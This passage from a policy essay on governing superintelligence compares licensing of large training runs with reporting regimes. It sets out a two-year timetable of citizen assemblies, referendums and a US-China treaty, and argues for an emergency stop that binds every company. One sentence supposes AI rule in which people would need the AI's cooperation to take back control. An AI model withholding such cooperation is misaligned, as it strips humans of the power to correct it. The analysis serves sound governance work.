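Requiring permission would help more than adding further checks. Under a system of reports and suspensions, a company can go ahead if it stays silent or the regulator is slow to act. If the company needed a licence before starting a large training run, it would have to apply and wait for approval, so a delay by the regulator would err on the side of safety. The company could still train illegally, but hiding the necessary chips and electricity is harder than leaving a measurement out of a report. The drawback is that a slow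 or timid regulator could hold up useful work for months.

The slow case calls for a different combination, because the decision needs wide consent and has to bind every country that could build superintelligence. A possible timetable for the two years is:

| Months | Public process | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Organisers recruit several assemblies to study the same question | The United States and China begin talks on a treaty, and other countries join |
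| 4–12 | The assemblies hear evidence and report | Negotiators agree how to check compliance |
| 13–18 | Campaigners and the press debate the reports | Legislatures draft laws and the wording of referendums |
| 19–22 | Countries that can hold referendums do so | Governments settle the terms of the treaty |
| 23–24 | New panels check whether governments followed the results | Enough countries ratify the treaty for it to take effect |

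Each stage has happened about this fast somewhere, but never in so many countries at once. The treaty talks would have to start before the assemblies reported, so negotiators would need to prepare for either answer. The timetable would probably slip, and if the companies can build until a decision is made, every delay favours them. A temporary ban, agreed at the start and lasting until the vote, would remove that advantage.

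Other designs fit into these combinations to different degrees. Wide ownership fits almost anywhere, because it mostly determines who profits. A company could use public consultations to write its model rules while the larger question was still undecided. Wide access fits badly with an emergency stop once people have their own copies of a powerful model. A secret national project could obey limits set by an assembly, but the public could not know whether it did. Rule by the AI itself fits only with a decision to hand over control, and people who changed their minds would need the AI's cooperation to take it back.

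In practice, the emergency stop has to come before the slow decision. A company that goes ahead in the urgent case could use the new model to build superintelligence well before two years had passed, while the assemblies were still hearing evidence. Stopping one company might only let a rival take the lead, as in the stag hunt, so the limits would have to apply to every company able to start such a run.
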